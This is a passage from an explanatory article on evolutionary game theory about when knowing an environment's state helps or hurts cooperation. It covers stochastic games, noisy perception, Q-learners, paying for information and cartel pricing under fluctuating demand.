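| GRIM | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| ALLD | 0.79 | 0.65 |

A Risker cooperates only after mutual defection. Against WSLS, it cycles through three rounds in which both players cooperate, then only WSLS cooperates, then both defect. With automatic return, the environment has recovered by the time both cooperate, so the Risker earns 0.8, 1.8 and 0 in these rounds. With conditional return, both cooperate in the worse state, so the Risker earns only 0.3 in that round and the same as before in the other two.

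Both informed and uninformed populations mostly cooperate in the conditional-return game, but uninformed ones cooperate more. Informed players can use WSLS too, and it is still an equilibrium. But they can also use strategies almost identical to WSLS, and these can spread by chance.

One such mutant differs from WSLS only when the environment is in the better state and, in the previous round, the mutant defected while the co-player cooperated. The mutant then cooperates, whereas a WSLS player would defect. This situation hardly ever arises among WSLS players. A one-sided defection in the better state leads to the worse state, so the previous round must have been played in the worse state. A one-sided defection there requires one of the players to err again while the pair is recovering from an earlier error, which happens in fewer than one round in 1,000 at an error rate of 1%. The mutant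 therefore earns almost exactly what WSLS players earn.

Uninformed players can't change their response in this rare case alone. An uninformed mutant that cooperates after defecting against a cooperator does so in both states, so it also cooperates after every ordinary slip of its own. The co-player defects in that round, so the mutant lowers its own payoff by cooperating and gets nothing back. Because this happens about once in 100 rounds, selection works against the mutant much more strongly.

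Another common strategy among informed players is to always cooperate in the better state and play TFT in the worse one. If one player defects by mistake in the better state, that player cooperates in the next round, which is enough to restore the better state. But if both players defect in the worse state, they keep defecting until one of them makes a mistake. Kleshnina and colleagues found that these strategies cooperate with WSLS players and with each other, but that only WSLS and strategies that behave identically are subgame perfect. Once strategies that are not subgame perfect have drifted into the population, defectors can occasionally invade.

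Ignorance helps in this game only when selection is fairly strong and b₁ is high. In the calculations of Kleshnina and colleagues, the benefit never exceeded about nine percentage points.

State information alone is also not enough. When players could respond only to the state and not to past actions, cooperation evolved in neither game. Against a player who cooperates in both states, a single defection gains 1 and reduces the next round's payoff by only b₁ − b₂ = 0.5. (Geng and colleagues derive a similar condition, δ(b₁ − b₂) > c, for Q-learners in the pasture game.) So the informed players in the automatic-return game succeeded because they could respond to both the state and the co-player's past actions.

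### All 64 deterministic games

A transition vector has six entries, so there are 2⁶ = 64 games in which each entry is 0 or 1. Kleshnina and colleagues first examined all 64 games in the limit of weak selection.

| Effect of state information under weak selection | Number of games |
|---|---|
| None, because players can't leave one of the states | 15 |
| None, because last round's actions reveal the state | 6 |
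| None, because opposite effects cancel out | 11 |
| More cooperation | 16 |
| Less cooperation | 16 |

The last two numbers are equal because of a symmetry. Without selection, a population spends equal time with every strategy, so its cooperation rate is the average of how often each strategy cooperates with itself. For uninformed players this average is always 50%, because every strategy has a counterpart with cooperation and defection swapped. For example, two WSLS players cooperate about 97% of the time, and two players using the counterpart of WSLS cooperate about 3% of the time. ALLC and ALLD are another such pair, and TFT, which cooperates with itself half the time, is its own counterpart.

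For informed players, one must also swap cooperation and defection in the transition rule, which usually produces a different game. If informed players cooperate 55% of the time in one game, they cooperate 45% in its mirror image. So for each game in which information increases cooperation, there is another in which it reduces cooperation by the same amount.

Kleshnina and colleagues also found a simple way to tell whether information raises or lowers cooperation. It uses the number of states that mutual cooperation leaves unchanged minus the number that mutual defection leaves unchanged. Except in the 32 neutral games, information raises cooperation if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative. The result is 1 for the automatic-return game and 0 for the conditional-return game, where information has no effect under vanishing selection.

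The count works because informed players have a separate response for each state. If mutual cooperation keeps the environment as it is, two informed cooperators need only one suitable response to keep cooperating indefinitely, and half of all strategies have it. If mutual cooperation keeps switching the state, they need a suitable response in both states, which only a quarter of strategies have. Uninformed players need only one suitable response in either case. The argument does not depend on b₁, b₂ or c, so the even split between helped and harmed games is weak evidence about populations that respond to payoffs.

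Stronger selection breaks the symmetry. Information remains neutral in the 21 games where players can't leave one of the states or can infer the state from last round's actions, but it raises cooperation in a clear majority of the other 43. Kleshnina and colleagues found only six games where ignorance had some benefit when selection was strong enough and b₁ high enough.

| Transition vector | Largest benefit of ignorance (percentage points) |
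|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1; 1, 1, 0) | 12.9 |
| (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0) | 9.0 |
| (1, 1, 0; 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |

Only the effects in the top two rows are sizeable. The second row is the conditional-return game, and the first is the same game except that players stay in the better state if they both defect there. In both games, WSLS is stable without state information if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. Even in these games, informed populations usually cooperate a good deal, which limits how much better uninformed populations can do.

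In all six games, mutual cooperation always leads to the better state, and some form of defection in the better state leads to the worse one. Six other games also have both features but are not in the table, including the automatic-return game, where information is a clear advantage. Kleshnina and colleagues found no simple rule that identifies the games with a benefit of ignorance under strong selection.

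### Slow recovery and Ambitious WSLS

Kleshnina and colleagues also returned to the slow-recovery game, (1, 0, 0; q, 0, 0), in which mutual cooperation restores the better state only with probability q and players can't always infer the state from their actions.

Since the better state never follows a defection, only five of an informed strategy's eight entries matter, which leaves 32 distinct strategies. Averaging their cooperation rates gives the value of information without selection:

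V = −3q(1 − q) / (64(1 + q)).

For 25 of the 32 strategies, the cooperation rate doesn't depend on q. One of the other seven cooperates in the worse state after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and otherwise defects. Two players who use it cooperate for an average of 1/q rounds until the environment recovers, then defect once, and the cycle repeats. They therefore cooperate in a fraction 1/(1 + q) of rounds, which is 83% at q = 0.2.

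V is negative for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so in this limit players always cooperate more when they don't know the state. The effect is tiny even at its largest, at q = √2 − 1 (about 0.41), where informed players cooperate 49.2% of the time and uninformed players 50%. Information makes no difference at q = 0, because players can't leave the worse state once they are in it, or at q = 1, because they can infer the state from their actions.

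Under strong selection, information tends to help cooperation when recovery is quick and hurt it when recovery is slow. At q = 0.2, with b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.3 as before, uninformed players used WSLS almost all the time. In informed populations, no strategy clearly prevailed, and ALLD was common enough to lower cooperation noticeably.

The main reason is a strategy called Ambitious WSLS. It is the same as WSLS, except that players defect after mutual cooperation if the environment is still in the worse state. Both strategies are equilibria, and both lead players back to full cooperation after a mistake, but Ambitious WSLS takes longer. Two WSLS players defect once after a mistake and then cooperate until the environment has recovered, which takes five rounds on average at q = 0.2. Two Ambitious WSLS players alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation until a cooperative round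 restores the environment. They also need five cooperative rounds on average, but with a round of mutual defection before each.

When the two strategies meet, the Ambitious WSLS player exploits the WSLS player. Each time a round of mutual cooperation fails to restore the environment, the WSLS player cooperates again while the Ambitious WSLS player defects. Both then defect once before cooperating again. The table shows the average payoff a player loses between a slip and full recovery, not counting the slip itself and assuming no further mistakes.

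| | Against WSLS | Against Ambitious WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS player loses | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| Ambitious WSLS player loses | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Each strategy earns more against itself than the other strategy earns against it, so either one, when rare, can spread only by chance. Ambitious WSLS needs much less luck, because it earns more than WSLS once about one player in seven uses it, whereas WSLS must reach about six in seven. Ambitious WSLS therefore also earns more when half the population uses each strategy, which in game theory means that it risk-dominates WSLS.

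A population that has switched to Ambitious WSLS recovers slowly from each mistake and is easier to invade. With a 1% error rate, two WSLS players cooperate 97% of the time and earn about 0.73 per round, while two Ambitious WSLS players cooperate 91% of the time and earn 0.68. A lone defector earns about 0.64 in either population, so its disadvantage is about half as large among Ambitious WSLS players. Uninformed players can't adopt Ambitious WSLS, because they can't tell whether mutual cooperation has restored the environment.

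### Other games with chance

The slow-recovery game is one of 192 families in which exactly one of the six entries is a probability and the others are 0 or 1. Information makes no difference in 24 of these families, because the players can't leave one of the states. Across the other 168, Kleshnina and colleagues found that information raised cooperation in most cases when payoffs mattered. Ignorance of the state notably helped most often when mutual cooperation kept players in the better state and mutual defection in either state led to the worse one.

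That pattern matches the mechanism in the examples. If the environment deteriorates after mutual defection, uninformed WSLS players can already sustain cooperation, so information has little left to improve and can only add strategies that destabilize cooperation. In *Does Staying Informed Help Us Cooperate?* (2023), an article from ISTA, the Austrian institute where part of the work took place, Kleshnina similarly says that ignorance is more likely to help in systems that naturally punish non-cooperation.

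To cover games in which several transitions depend on chance, Kleshnina and colleagues let each of the six transition probabilities be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 games. Information about the state raised cooperation in most of these games. It lowered cooperation in a smaller but not negligible number, often by very little.

These counts cover mathematical possibilities, and real environments may not be spread evenly across them. Many of the 64 deterministic games are odd, such as those in which the environment improves only after mutual defection. The conditional-return and slow-recovery games, by contrast, plausibly describe a resource that people can damage and restore. Ignorance could therefore be beneficial more often in practice than in the census, or less often.

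Knowing the environment's state can also either raise or lower cooperation in games with more than two players. Kleshnina and colleagues found one example of each in groups of three with no selection.

### How far the results depend on the model

Uninformed players fail in the automatic-return game because their memory is short. Suppose instead that players remember two rounds and respond to any one-sided defection with two rounds of mutual defection before they cooperate again. After a first defection, they take the same sequence of actions as players who follow the informed rule in Ann's table, without seeing the state. The defector again gains 1 and loses 2.1. A player who defects when cooperation is due to resume gains 1 and loses 1.6. Two rounds of memory can therefore replace state information in this game, at least for players who already use the strategy.

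Whether such a strategy would evolve is a separate question. Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raises cooperation in a fixed game, but Kleshnina and colleagues didn't test longer memory in stochastic games. The strategy studied in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) is one attempt to go beyond reactive and memory-one strategies when the environment changes.

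Uninformed players must also disregard what they could infer from their own payoffs. In the slow-recovery game, a player who has just earned 0.8 from mutual cooperation could infer that the environment is still in the better state, while one who earned 0.3 could infer only that it may have recovered. In the automatic-return game, payoffs wouldn't help with the crucial decision, because mutual defection yields 0 in both states.

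The size of the strategy set also matters. In the uninformed population, one mutant in 16 is WSLS. In the informed version of the conditional-return game, only four of the 256 strategies, or one in 64, behave exactly like WSLS. After defectors have taken over, informed populations therefore wait longer on average for a WSLS mutant, although other cooperative strategies may appear first. So V combines the effect of information with the effect of searching a larger set of strategies at random. People who learned the state of a fishery wouldn't necessarily try every possible response to it.

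Several checks support the contrast between the two time-out games. Information still helped in the automatic-return game when players could cooperate with any probability between 0 and 1, and ignorance still helped in the conditional-return game when b₁ was high enough. The results were also similar when players instead learned by comparing their payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned them. But the benefit of ignorance was less robust than the benefit of information. Kleshnina and colleagues found it only for some values of the error rate, the discount factor and the mutation rate. One would expect this if the benefit depends on near-copies of WSLS spreading by chance in a population of 100.

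The model could also overestimate cooperation rates in both the informed and the uninformed population, because its imitators compare exact long-run payoffs. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, imperfect payoff memory also reduces cooperation among memory-one players, and the loss is largest under strong selection. It is unclear how this would affect V.

A higher cooperation rate also doesn't always mean that players are better off. Two uninformed WSLS players cooperate 97% of the time in any environment, because they don't respond to its state. In the slow-recovery game, they earn 0.77 per round at q = 1, 0.73 at q = 0.2 and 0.64 at q = 0.05, because more of their cooperation takes place in the worse state as q falls. Players who cooperate more can even earn less than those who cooperate less. At q = 0.2, the players described above who stop cooperating whenever the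 environment recovers cooperate 83% of the time and earn 0.25 per round, while two TFT players who make very rare mistakes cooperate only 50% of the time but earn 0.275. V doesn't reflect this difference in earnings, so a positive V alone doesn't show that information increased the population's earnings.

The model compares a population in which everyone knows the state with one in which nobody does. In practice, some people may know more than others or have only a rough idea of the state, which could greatly change the benefit of ignorance. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021), two learners could reach mutual cooperation when both were uncertain about the state, but the mutual benefit disappeared when only one was.

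## Noisy and unequal knowledge of the state

People who share a resource usually have incomplete information about its condition, and some know more than others. One fisher may have only last year's catch to go by, while a competitor has a recent survey. In models of such partial knowledge, players can cooperate more when their information is poor, but a well-informed player can also exploit a poorly informed one.

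### Two games that players can't tell apart

Suppose two players meet once and face, with equal chance, either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The table lists a player's payoffs.

| | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the co-player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

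If neither player knows which game they are in, only their average payoffs matter. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because a player who cooperates alone earns 0 instead of 1.

If both players know which game they are playing, they defect in the prisoner's dilemma and each get 1. Even if they always cooperate in the stag hunt and each get 5, their average payoff is only (1 + 5)/2 = 3.

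If only one player knows the state, that player can defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the stag hunt, which earns an average of 4.5 against an uninformed player who always cooperates. The uninformed player earns 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the stag hunt, an average of 2.5, but has no better option, because always defecting would earn 1.5.

Ignorance helps here because defecting against a cooperator gains 1 in the prisoner's dilemma but loses 3 in the stag hunt. Players who can't tell the games apart can't take the gain without risking the loss. Ignorance helps as long as the game is the prisoner's dilemma at most three quarters of the time. It wouldn't help if both games were donation games, because defecting would then gain c in both.

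### Blurred observations

Suppose each player gets a reading of which game they are in, and each reading is wrong with probability n, independently of the other. At n = 0 both players are fully informed, and at n = 0.5 a reading is no better than a coin toss.

A player whose reading indicates the prisoner's dilemma, and whose co-player always cooperates, gains 1 by defecting if the reading is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. Cooperating is at least as good if 3n ≥ 1 − n, or

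n ≥ 1/4.

Below this level, the players' best equilibrium is to follow their readings. Their average payoff is then 3 − 3n + 2n², which falls as the readings get worse, from 3 at n = 0 to about 2.4 at n = 1/4. Beyond that point, they can earn 4 each by always cooperating, but they may not do so, because following the readings remains an equilibrium up to n = 0.5.

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, Barfuss and Mann studied whether Q-learners reach such outcomes. Their agents had no memory of past rounds and treated each reading as if it were the true state. Each round was equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, regardless of the agents' earlier actions.

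An agent's rewards depend on the true state, but its table has rows only for readings. To work out what an agent learns on average, Barfuss and Mann therefore needed the probability of each state given a reading, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(state given reading) = P(reading given state) × P(state) / P(reading).

When both states are equally common, this is simply 1 − n for the state that the reading indicates. In a stochastic game, however, the players' behaviour determines how common each state is. Suppose cooperation keeps a pasture rich 90% of the time and herders misread its condition one time in four. When a herder thinks the pasture is depleted, it is actually rich with probability

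0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75.

The agents don't make this calculation themselves. It enters their estimates through the rewards that they receive after each reading.

Barfuss and Mann started the agents from 100 random policies at each noise level. Their payoffs differed from those above: agents who always cooperated averaged 5, and agents who always defected averaged 0. Without noise, the agents learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and, from most starting points, to cooperate in the stag hunt. A little noise lowered their rewards, because they also defected whenever they mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma.

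Above a critical noise level, cooperating after either reading became stable. In a narrow range of noise, agents could end up with 0, about 2 or 5, depending on where they started. With still more noise, only 0 and 5 remained possible. Noise therefore made full cooperation possible without ruling out full defection. Learning also became much slower near the critical level.

By contrast, when only one agent had blurred readings, low noise reduced only that agent's reward. At high noise, that agent learned to always cooperate, while the informed agent kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged a reward above 5. Similarly, in the worked example, the poorly informed player's payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 as n rises to 1/4, then stays at 2.5. The informed player's payoff jumps from 2.75 to 4.5 at n = 1/4.

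Barfuss and Mann therefore doubt that useful ignorance would evolve among competing individuals. It might require an authority that controls the flow of information, or an environment that is hard to observe.

Barfuss and Mann also found that imprecise knowledge can help an agent that has nobody to cooperate with. A single agent harvested a regrowing stock with six to nine levels, and they tried every way of lumping neighbouring levels together. Lumping usually made learning faster, by around 10%, but lowered the agent's reward in most cases. In a few cases it raised the reward by around 1%, because the agent then behaved as if it were more patient. A perfectly rational decision-maker couldn't gain from discarding information, so this gain comes from how the agent learns.

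### Misreading the state of a shared resource

Barfuss and Mann's agents could neither change the state nor reciprocate. *Noisy information channel mediated prevention of the tragedy of the commons* (Mondal and Chakraborty, 2024) studies stochastic games in which players can do both but may misread the state. It uses the pasture, conditional-return and automatic-return games from earlier sections, in which restoring the better state requires two, one and no cooperators, respectively.

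The benefits were b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, with c = 1. Strategies spread by imitation and rare mutation in a population of 100 that began with everyone defecting.

A player who misreads the state uses the response meant for the other state. If a strategy cooperates with probability p in the actual state and p′ in the other, the player's real probability of cooperating is

(1 − n)p + np′.

Mondal and Chakraborty compared the 256 deterministic memory-one strategies with the 16 deterministic reactive ones. Memory-one players cooperated at high rates in all three games, and noise had little effect on this. Without noise, reactive players rarely cooperated in the pasture and automatic-return games but cooperated more often in the conditional-return game. Enough noise greatly increased their cooperation in the first two games but reduced it in the conditional-return game.

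A player needs to remember their own last action to use WSLS, which punishes defectors and recovers from mistakes. A deterministic reactive player has to build a strategy from simpler rules such as TFT, which punishes defectors but doesn't recover from mistakes, and ALLC, which recovers but doesn't punish.

Noise can blend a player's strategies for the two states. If a player always cooperates in the better state and plays TFT in the worse one, then at n = 0.5 this player always cooperates after the co-player cooperated and cooperates half the time after the co-player defected, which is generous TFT with g = 1/2. The table gives the average payoff of two such players, and of an ALLD player who faces one of them, when mistakes in carrying out actions are very rare.

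| Game | Two such players, n = 0 | ALLD, n = 0 | Two such players, n = 0.5 | ALLD, n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Automatic return | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Conditional return | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

In the pasture game without noise, after a mistake the two players take turns defecting in the worse state, and the pasture can't recover until one of them makes another mistake. Noise lets them forgive. In the automatic-return game, the better state comes back every other round, and the defector earns 2 each time. Noise makes players retaliate in the better state too, which lowers the defector's payoff.

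Without noise, the strategy already recovers from a slip in the conditional-return game, and a defector stays in the worse state and earns nothing. With noise, players sometimes cooperate with the defector in that state, which also brings back the better state for the defector to exploit.

#### How much noise the pasture game needs

Players may also misread one state more often than the other. Let n₁ be the probability of misreading the better state and n₂ the probability of misreading the worse one. In the pasture game, Mondal and Chakraborty found cooperation at any n₁ as long as n₂ was between roughly 0.17 and 0.83.

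These limits follow from what an ALLD player earns against two strategies. One plays TFT in the better state and always cooperates in the worse one. A defector keeps the pasture in the worse state and receives b₂ whenever the co-player reads that state correctly. Cooperators earn b₁ − c = 1 from each other, so they do better than the defector if

1.2 × (1 − n₂) < 1, or n₂ > 1/6.

The other strategy is the one in the table, which always cooperates in the better state and plays TFT in the worse one. A defector playing against it receives b₂ only when the co-player misreads the state. Cooperators do better if 1.2 × n₂ < 1, which means n₂ < 5/6. The value of n₁ doesn't matter because the defector is hardly ever in the better state.

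Stability against ALLD doesn't fully explain how the population evolves. Mondal and Chakraborty needed two more strategies to reproduce its evolution. TFT in both states helps displace the original defectors, and unconditional cooperation lets defectors return.

#### Ignorance or randomness?

In Mondal and Chakraborty's model, where players misread the state with probability n, the results are the same for n and 1 − n because players can swap their responses to the two states. A player who misreads the state 90% of the time therefore knows as much about it as one who misreads it 10% of the time. Readings are least informative at n = 0.5, where they don't depend on the state.

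At n = 0.5, players know as little about the state as the uninformed players studied by Kleshnina and colleagues, who responded to the same events in the same way every time. But a player at n = 0.5 whose strategy has different responses for the two states chooses between them at random, so its response to the same events can vary.

Mondal and Chakraborty's results suggest that this randomness matters more than the ignorance. If players always think they are in the worse state (n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0), their readings again carry no information but no longer make their responses random. Near these values, reactive players mostly defected in all three games. Noise therefore helped because it let deterministic players mix their responses. Players who could randomize deliberately could use generous TFT without misreading the state.

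Randomness may also help explain why the two studies differ. Kleshnina and colleagues found that uninformed memory-one players mostly defected in the automatic-return game, whereas Mondal and Chakraborty's memory-one players cooperated there even at n = 0.5. One reason could be the higher benefit in the second study, b₁ = 2 instead of 1.8. Another could be that at n = 0.5, a player who uses WSLS in one state and GRIM in the other ends up playing the harsher variant of WSLS described earlier, which returns to cooperation only half the time after mutual defection.

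Mondal and Chakraborty describe their results as an inverse relationship between cooperation and information. They measured how much information the readings provide about the state, as a share of the maximum possible, and found that this share fell sharply wherever noise produced high cooperation. Cooperation itself may be part of the reason for the fall, because cooperative players spend most of their time in the better state and have little left to learn from a reading. At n = 0.1, a reading provides 0.53 bits of information if the two states are equally common, but only about 0.025 bits if the better state occurs 99% of the time.

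The benefit of noise also depends on the order of moves. When players took turns instead of moving at the same time, noise still helped reactive players considerably in the pasture game but made little difference in the other two games.

### Perception in larger populations

Players can also have noisy information about a resource that a whole population shares. In *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics*, Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) modelled a resource whose level varies continuously. Players receive a noisy signal of this level and consider the resource plentiful if the signal exceeds a threshold. They can harvest quickly, which shrinks the resource, or slowly, which lets it grow. Neither player knows what signal the other received, so this is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information that affects their preferences.

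Patra and colleagues found that noise could keep the resource from disappearing. But they assumed that players prefer to harvest slowly when they think the resource is depleted, as in the models of shared environments that produce cycles. On the pasture, a herder who mistakenly believes the grass is depleted has no such reason to hold back.

People can also correct their perceptions by listening to others. In *Perceptual Rationality* (2025), players have their own estimates of what a public good costs and what it is worth, and they give some weight s to the group's view. A player cooperates if

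(1 − s) × own estimate of the net value + s × the group's estimate

is positive. If a player puts the net value at 1 and the group puts it at −2, the player defects once s exceeds 1/3. Listening to others can only turn optimists into defectors and pessimists into cooperators, so its effect on cooperation depends on how opinions are distributed.

### When learners need to see the state

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that information about the environment increased cooperation among Q-learners (*Environmental information perception enhances cooperation in stochastic public goods games via Q-learning*). This seems to conflict with Barfuss and Mann's result, since they also used Q-learners. A likely reason for the difference is that agents' actions affect the next state in a stochastic game, whereas chance alone determined it in Barfuss and Mann's dilemma.

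A Q-learner on the pasture that remembers nothing and can't see the grass has only one row in its table, so its estimate of future rewards is the same after either action. If it averages over many rounds before it updates its behaviour, as in Barfuss and Mann's calculations, cooperating earns exactly c less than defecting, and the agent learns to defect.

If the agent can see whether the pasture is rich or depleted, its table has a row for each state. It can then learn that a rich pasture is worth more and that cooperation helps keep it rich. This is why Q-learners that respond only to the state can cooperate when δ(b₁ − b₂) > c, the condition from the previous section. An agent that remembers past actions has another way to connect its behaviour with later rewards, so it may depend less on seeing the state.

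More information of other kinds isn't always better for Q-learners. Ku and colleagues found that cooperation on networks peaked when agents had an intermediate amount of information about their neighbours.

### Inferring the co-player's strategy

A player can also use Bayes' rule to learn about the co-player, as in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*. A Bayesian TFT player sees the state correctly and infers how likely the co-player is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection in each of the two states.

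The player starts by considering all combinations of these four probabilities equally likely. After each round, the player updates this belief using the state and the co-player's action, then adopts the most likely combination as their own strategy for the next round. Bayesian TFT therefore copies an estimate of the co-player's whole strategy, not just the last action. With δ = 0.9, the players have only ten rounds on average to form this estimate.

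With b₁ = 10, b₂ = 2 and c = 1, Bayesian TFT did better than 10 of the 16 deterministic reactive strategies in the pasture game, 9 in the automatic-return game and 8 in the conditional-return game. In the pasture game, it resisted invasion by ALLD but not by ALLC, because two Bayesian players occasionally defect against each other and so earn less than two unconditional cooperators. Once ALLC has taken over, ALLD can invade.

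In simulated evolution, cooperation was much higher when Bayesian TFT was available, especially in the automatic-return game. But the simulations left out all the reactive strategies that play TFT or ALLC in the better state, so the eight remaining competitors all defected there after the co-player had cooperated. The results therefore show that Bayesian TFT can replace uncooperative strategies, but not that it would evolve in competition with ordinary reciprocators.

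### Paying to know the state

So far, players have had no choice about how much they know. If they can buy information, the decision to buy it can itself be a social dilemma. Suppose that, before playing the game at the start of this section, each player can pay a price k to find out whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Assume also that players cooperate whenever this is an equilibrium. A player's average payoffs are:

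| | Co-player doesn't buy | Co-player buys |
|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't buy | 4 | 2.5 |
| Player buys | 4.5 − k | 3 − k |

If the price of information, k, is below 0.5, each player does better by buying it, whatever the other does. Both then buy, and each earns 3 − k. If k is above 0.5, neither buys and each earns 4, so both players are better off at the higher price.

Information can also prevent waste. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models groups that must reach a threshold of contributions to avoid a collective loss. The threshold is uncertain, and players can pay to learn it before deciding whether to contribute. The model includes players who buy this information and respond to whether the threshold is high or low, and players who don't buy it and either always or never contribute.

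An example with a group of four shows why players might respond in opposite ways. Suppose the group is equally likely to need two or four contributors, and avoiding the loss is worth the cost of contributing. If the other three players contribute, a fourth contribution matters only when the threshold is four. If only one other player contributes, a second contribution matters only when the threshold is two, because the group can't reach four. In both cases, a player who would otherwise always contribute saves half the cost of contributing on average by learning the threshold, and should be willing to pay up to that amount to learn it.

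The same information can harm the group if everyone uses it in the same way. If all four players contribute only when the threshold is four, nobody contributes when it is two, and the group suffers a loss that two players could have prevented.

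## Why information can hurt cooperation even among fully rational players

If two players meet only once and both possible games are donation games, they can't benefit from not knowing which one they are playing. In repeated play, not knowing can help, because players who make no mistakes and can use any strategy may still cooperate less when they know the current payoffs, even if every round is a donation game.

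### A cost that varies

Suppose b = 3 in every round, but the cost of cooperating is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the past. Both players threaten to defect forever after a defection, as in GRIM, and in every round they choose the same action as each other unless one deviates.

Players who don't know the present cost expect to save 1.5 by defecting. They also expect to lose 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in every later round. They can therefore cooperate in every round if

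1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Informed players face the same future loss, but in an expensive round they save 2 by defecting. To cooperate in every round they need

1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 4/7 (about 0.57).

At δ = 0.55, the future loss is worth 1.83, which is more than 1.5 but less than 2. Uninformed players cooperate in every round and earn 1.5 per round. Informed players can cooperate only in low-cost rounds, so they cooperate half as often and earn 1 per round.

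The threat of punishment is stronger than it needs to be in low-cost rounds and too weak in high-cost ones. Players who don't know the cost face only the average temptation to defect, so the extra strength in low-cost rounds makes up for the weakness in high-cost ones. Informed players would both be better off if they could agree to ignore the cost, but neither would keep that agreement in a high-cost round.

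The players can recover a little of the lost payoff by trading favours. In an expensive round, a coin toss picks one player to help alone, and the other returns the favour in the next round. If that round is expensive too, the first player then owes a favour. At δ = 0.55 this is an equilibrium and gives a payoff of about 1.11 per round, still well below 1.5.

### Price cuts in booms

Economists have studied this problem in cartels, where firms cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) analyses firms that collude without a binding contract while demand fluctuates. Every firm sees current demand before setting its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The punishment is a return to competitive prices, and if demand is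 independent from one period to the next, the firm loses as much from this punishment in a boom as in a slump.

When demand is high enough, a firm gains more from undercutting than it loses from the punishment. The firms then agree on a lower price, just low enough that undercutting doesn't pay. Economists call these episodes price wars, even though no firm has broken the agreement and no punishment takes place.

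For example, suppose two firms have no production costs and can together sell s − p units at price p. Slumps, when s is 2, and booms, when s is 4, are equally likely. A monopolist would charge s/2 and earn s²/4, which is 1 in a slump and 4 in a boom. Firms that can't see demand charge 1.5 in both. The table shows the best the two firms can do if they always set the same price.

| δ | Boom price if informed | Average joint profit if informed | Average joint profit if uninformed |
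|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 2.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.65 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

At δ = 0.55, informed firms charge 1 in a slump and less than half that in a boom. At δ = 0.65, they are patient enough to charge the monopoly price in both, and knowing demand raises their profit because they can adjust their price to it.

Firms can lower their price gradually, whereas a player in the donation game either cooperates or defects. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one. Such firms abandon collusion completely when demand is above a cutoff. This lowers their expected future profits, which weakens the punishment, so they can collude in fewer states.

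Rotemberg and Saloner supported their theory with evidence from American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) note in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* that later tests have typically supported a rival theory, in which prices rise and fall with demand.

They also show that if someone controls what a cartel's members know about demand, the cartel can earn more than it would by cutting prices in booms. In their model, an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, observes demand and chooses what to tell the firms. The most profitable policy is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise only that it is above the cutoff. At every level of demand, prices are then at least as high as they would be if the firms always knew the exact level.

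The two firms in the example could use a similar policy at δ = 0.55. Suppose the intermediary announces half of the slumps, chosen at random, and otherwise stays silent. When it is silent, the probability of a boom is 2/3 and average demand is 3.33, so the firms charge 1.67. Their average profit is 2.33, more than they could earn with full information or with none.

Some cartels have limited their members' information. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, a bidding ring of construction firms. Before the ring bid on its largest project, its director told members he would collect the detailed plans the town had handed out. Without the plans, members would find it harder to estimate the project's cost, and so harder to undercut the agreed bid.

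### News about the next game

Information about the future can hurt cooperation in a similar way. Suppose that cooperating always costs 1, but the benefit is 2 or 4 with equal chance in each round. Players know the current benefit, but defecting saves them 1 whatever it is. Without a forecast, they expect mutual cooperation to be worth 2 to each of them in every later round, so they can always cooperate if δ ≥ 1/3.

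Now suppose that before acting, they also learn the next round's benefit. If it will be 2, cooperating in that round is worth only 1 to each of them. At δ = 0.4, a player who defects after this bad forecast gains 1 and loses

0.4 × 1 + 0.4² × 2/0.6 = 0.93,

even if the players would otherwise cooperate for ever. They therefore can't cooperate after a bad forecast. But then they will cooperate in at most half of all future rounds, which also reduces what they can lose after a good forecast, to

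0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4² × 1/0.6 = 0.87.

This is again less than 1, so players who always act alike can't cooperate at all. Without the forecast they would earn 2 per round.

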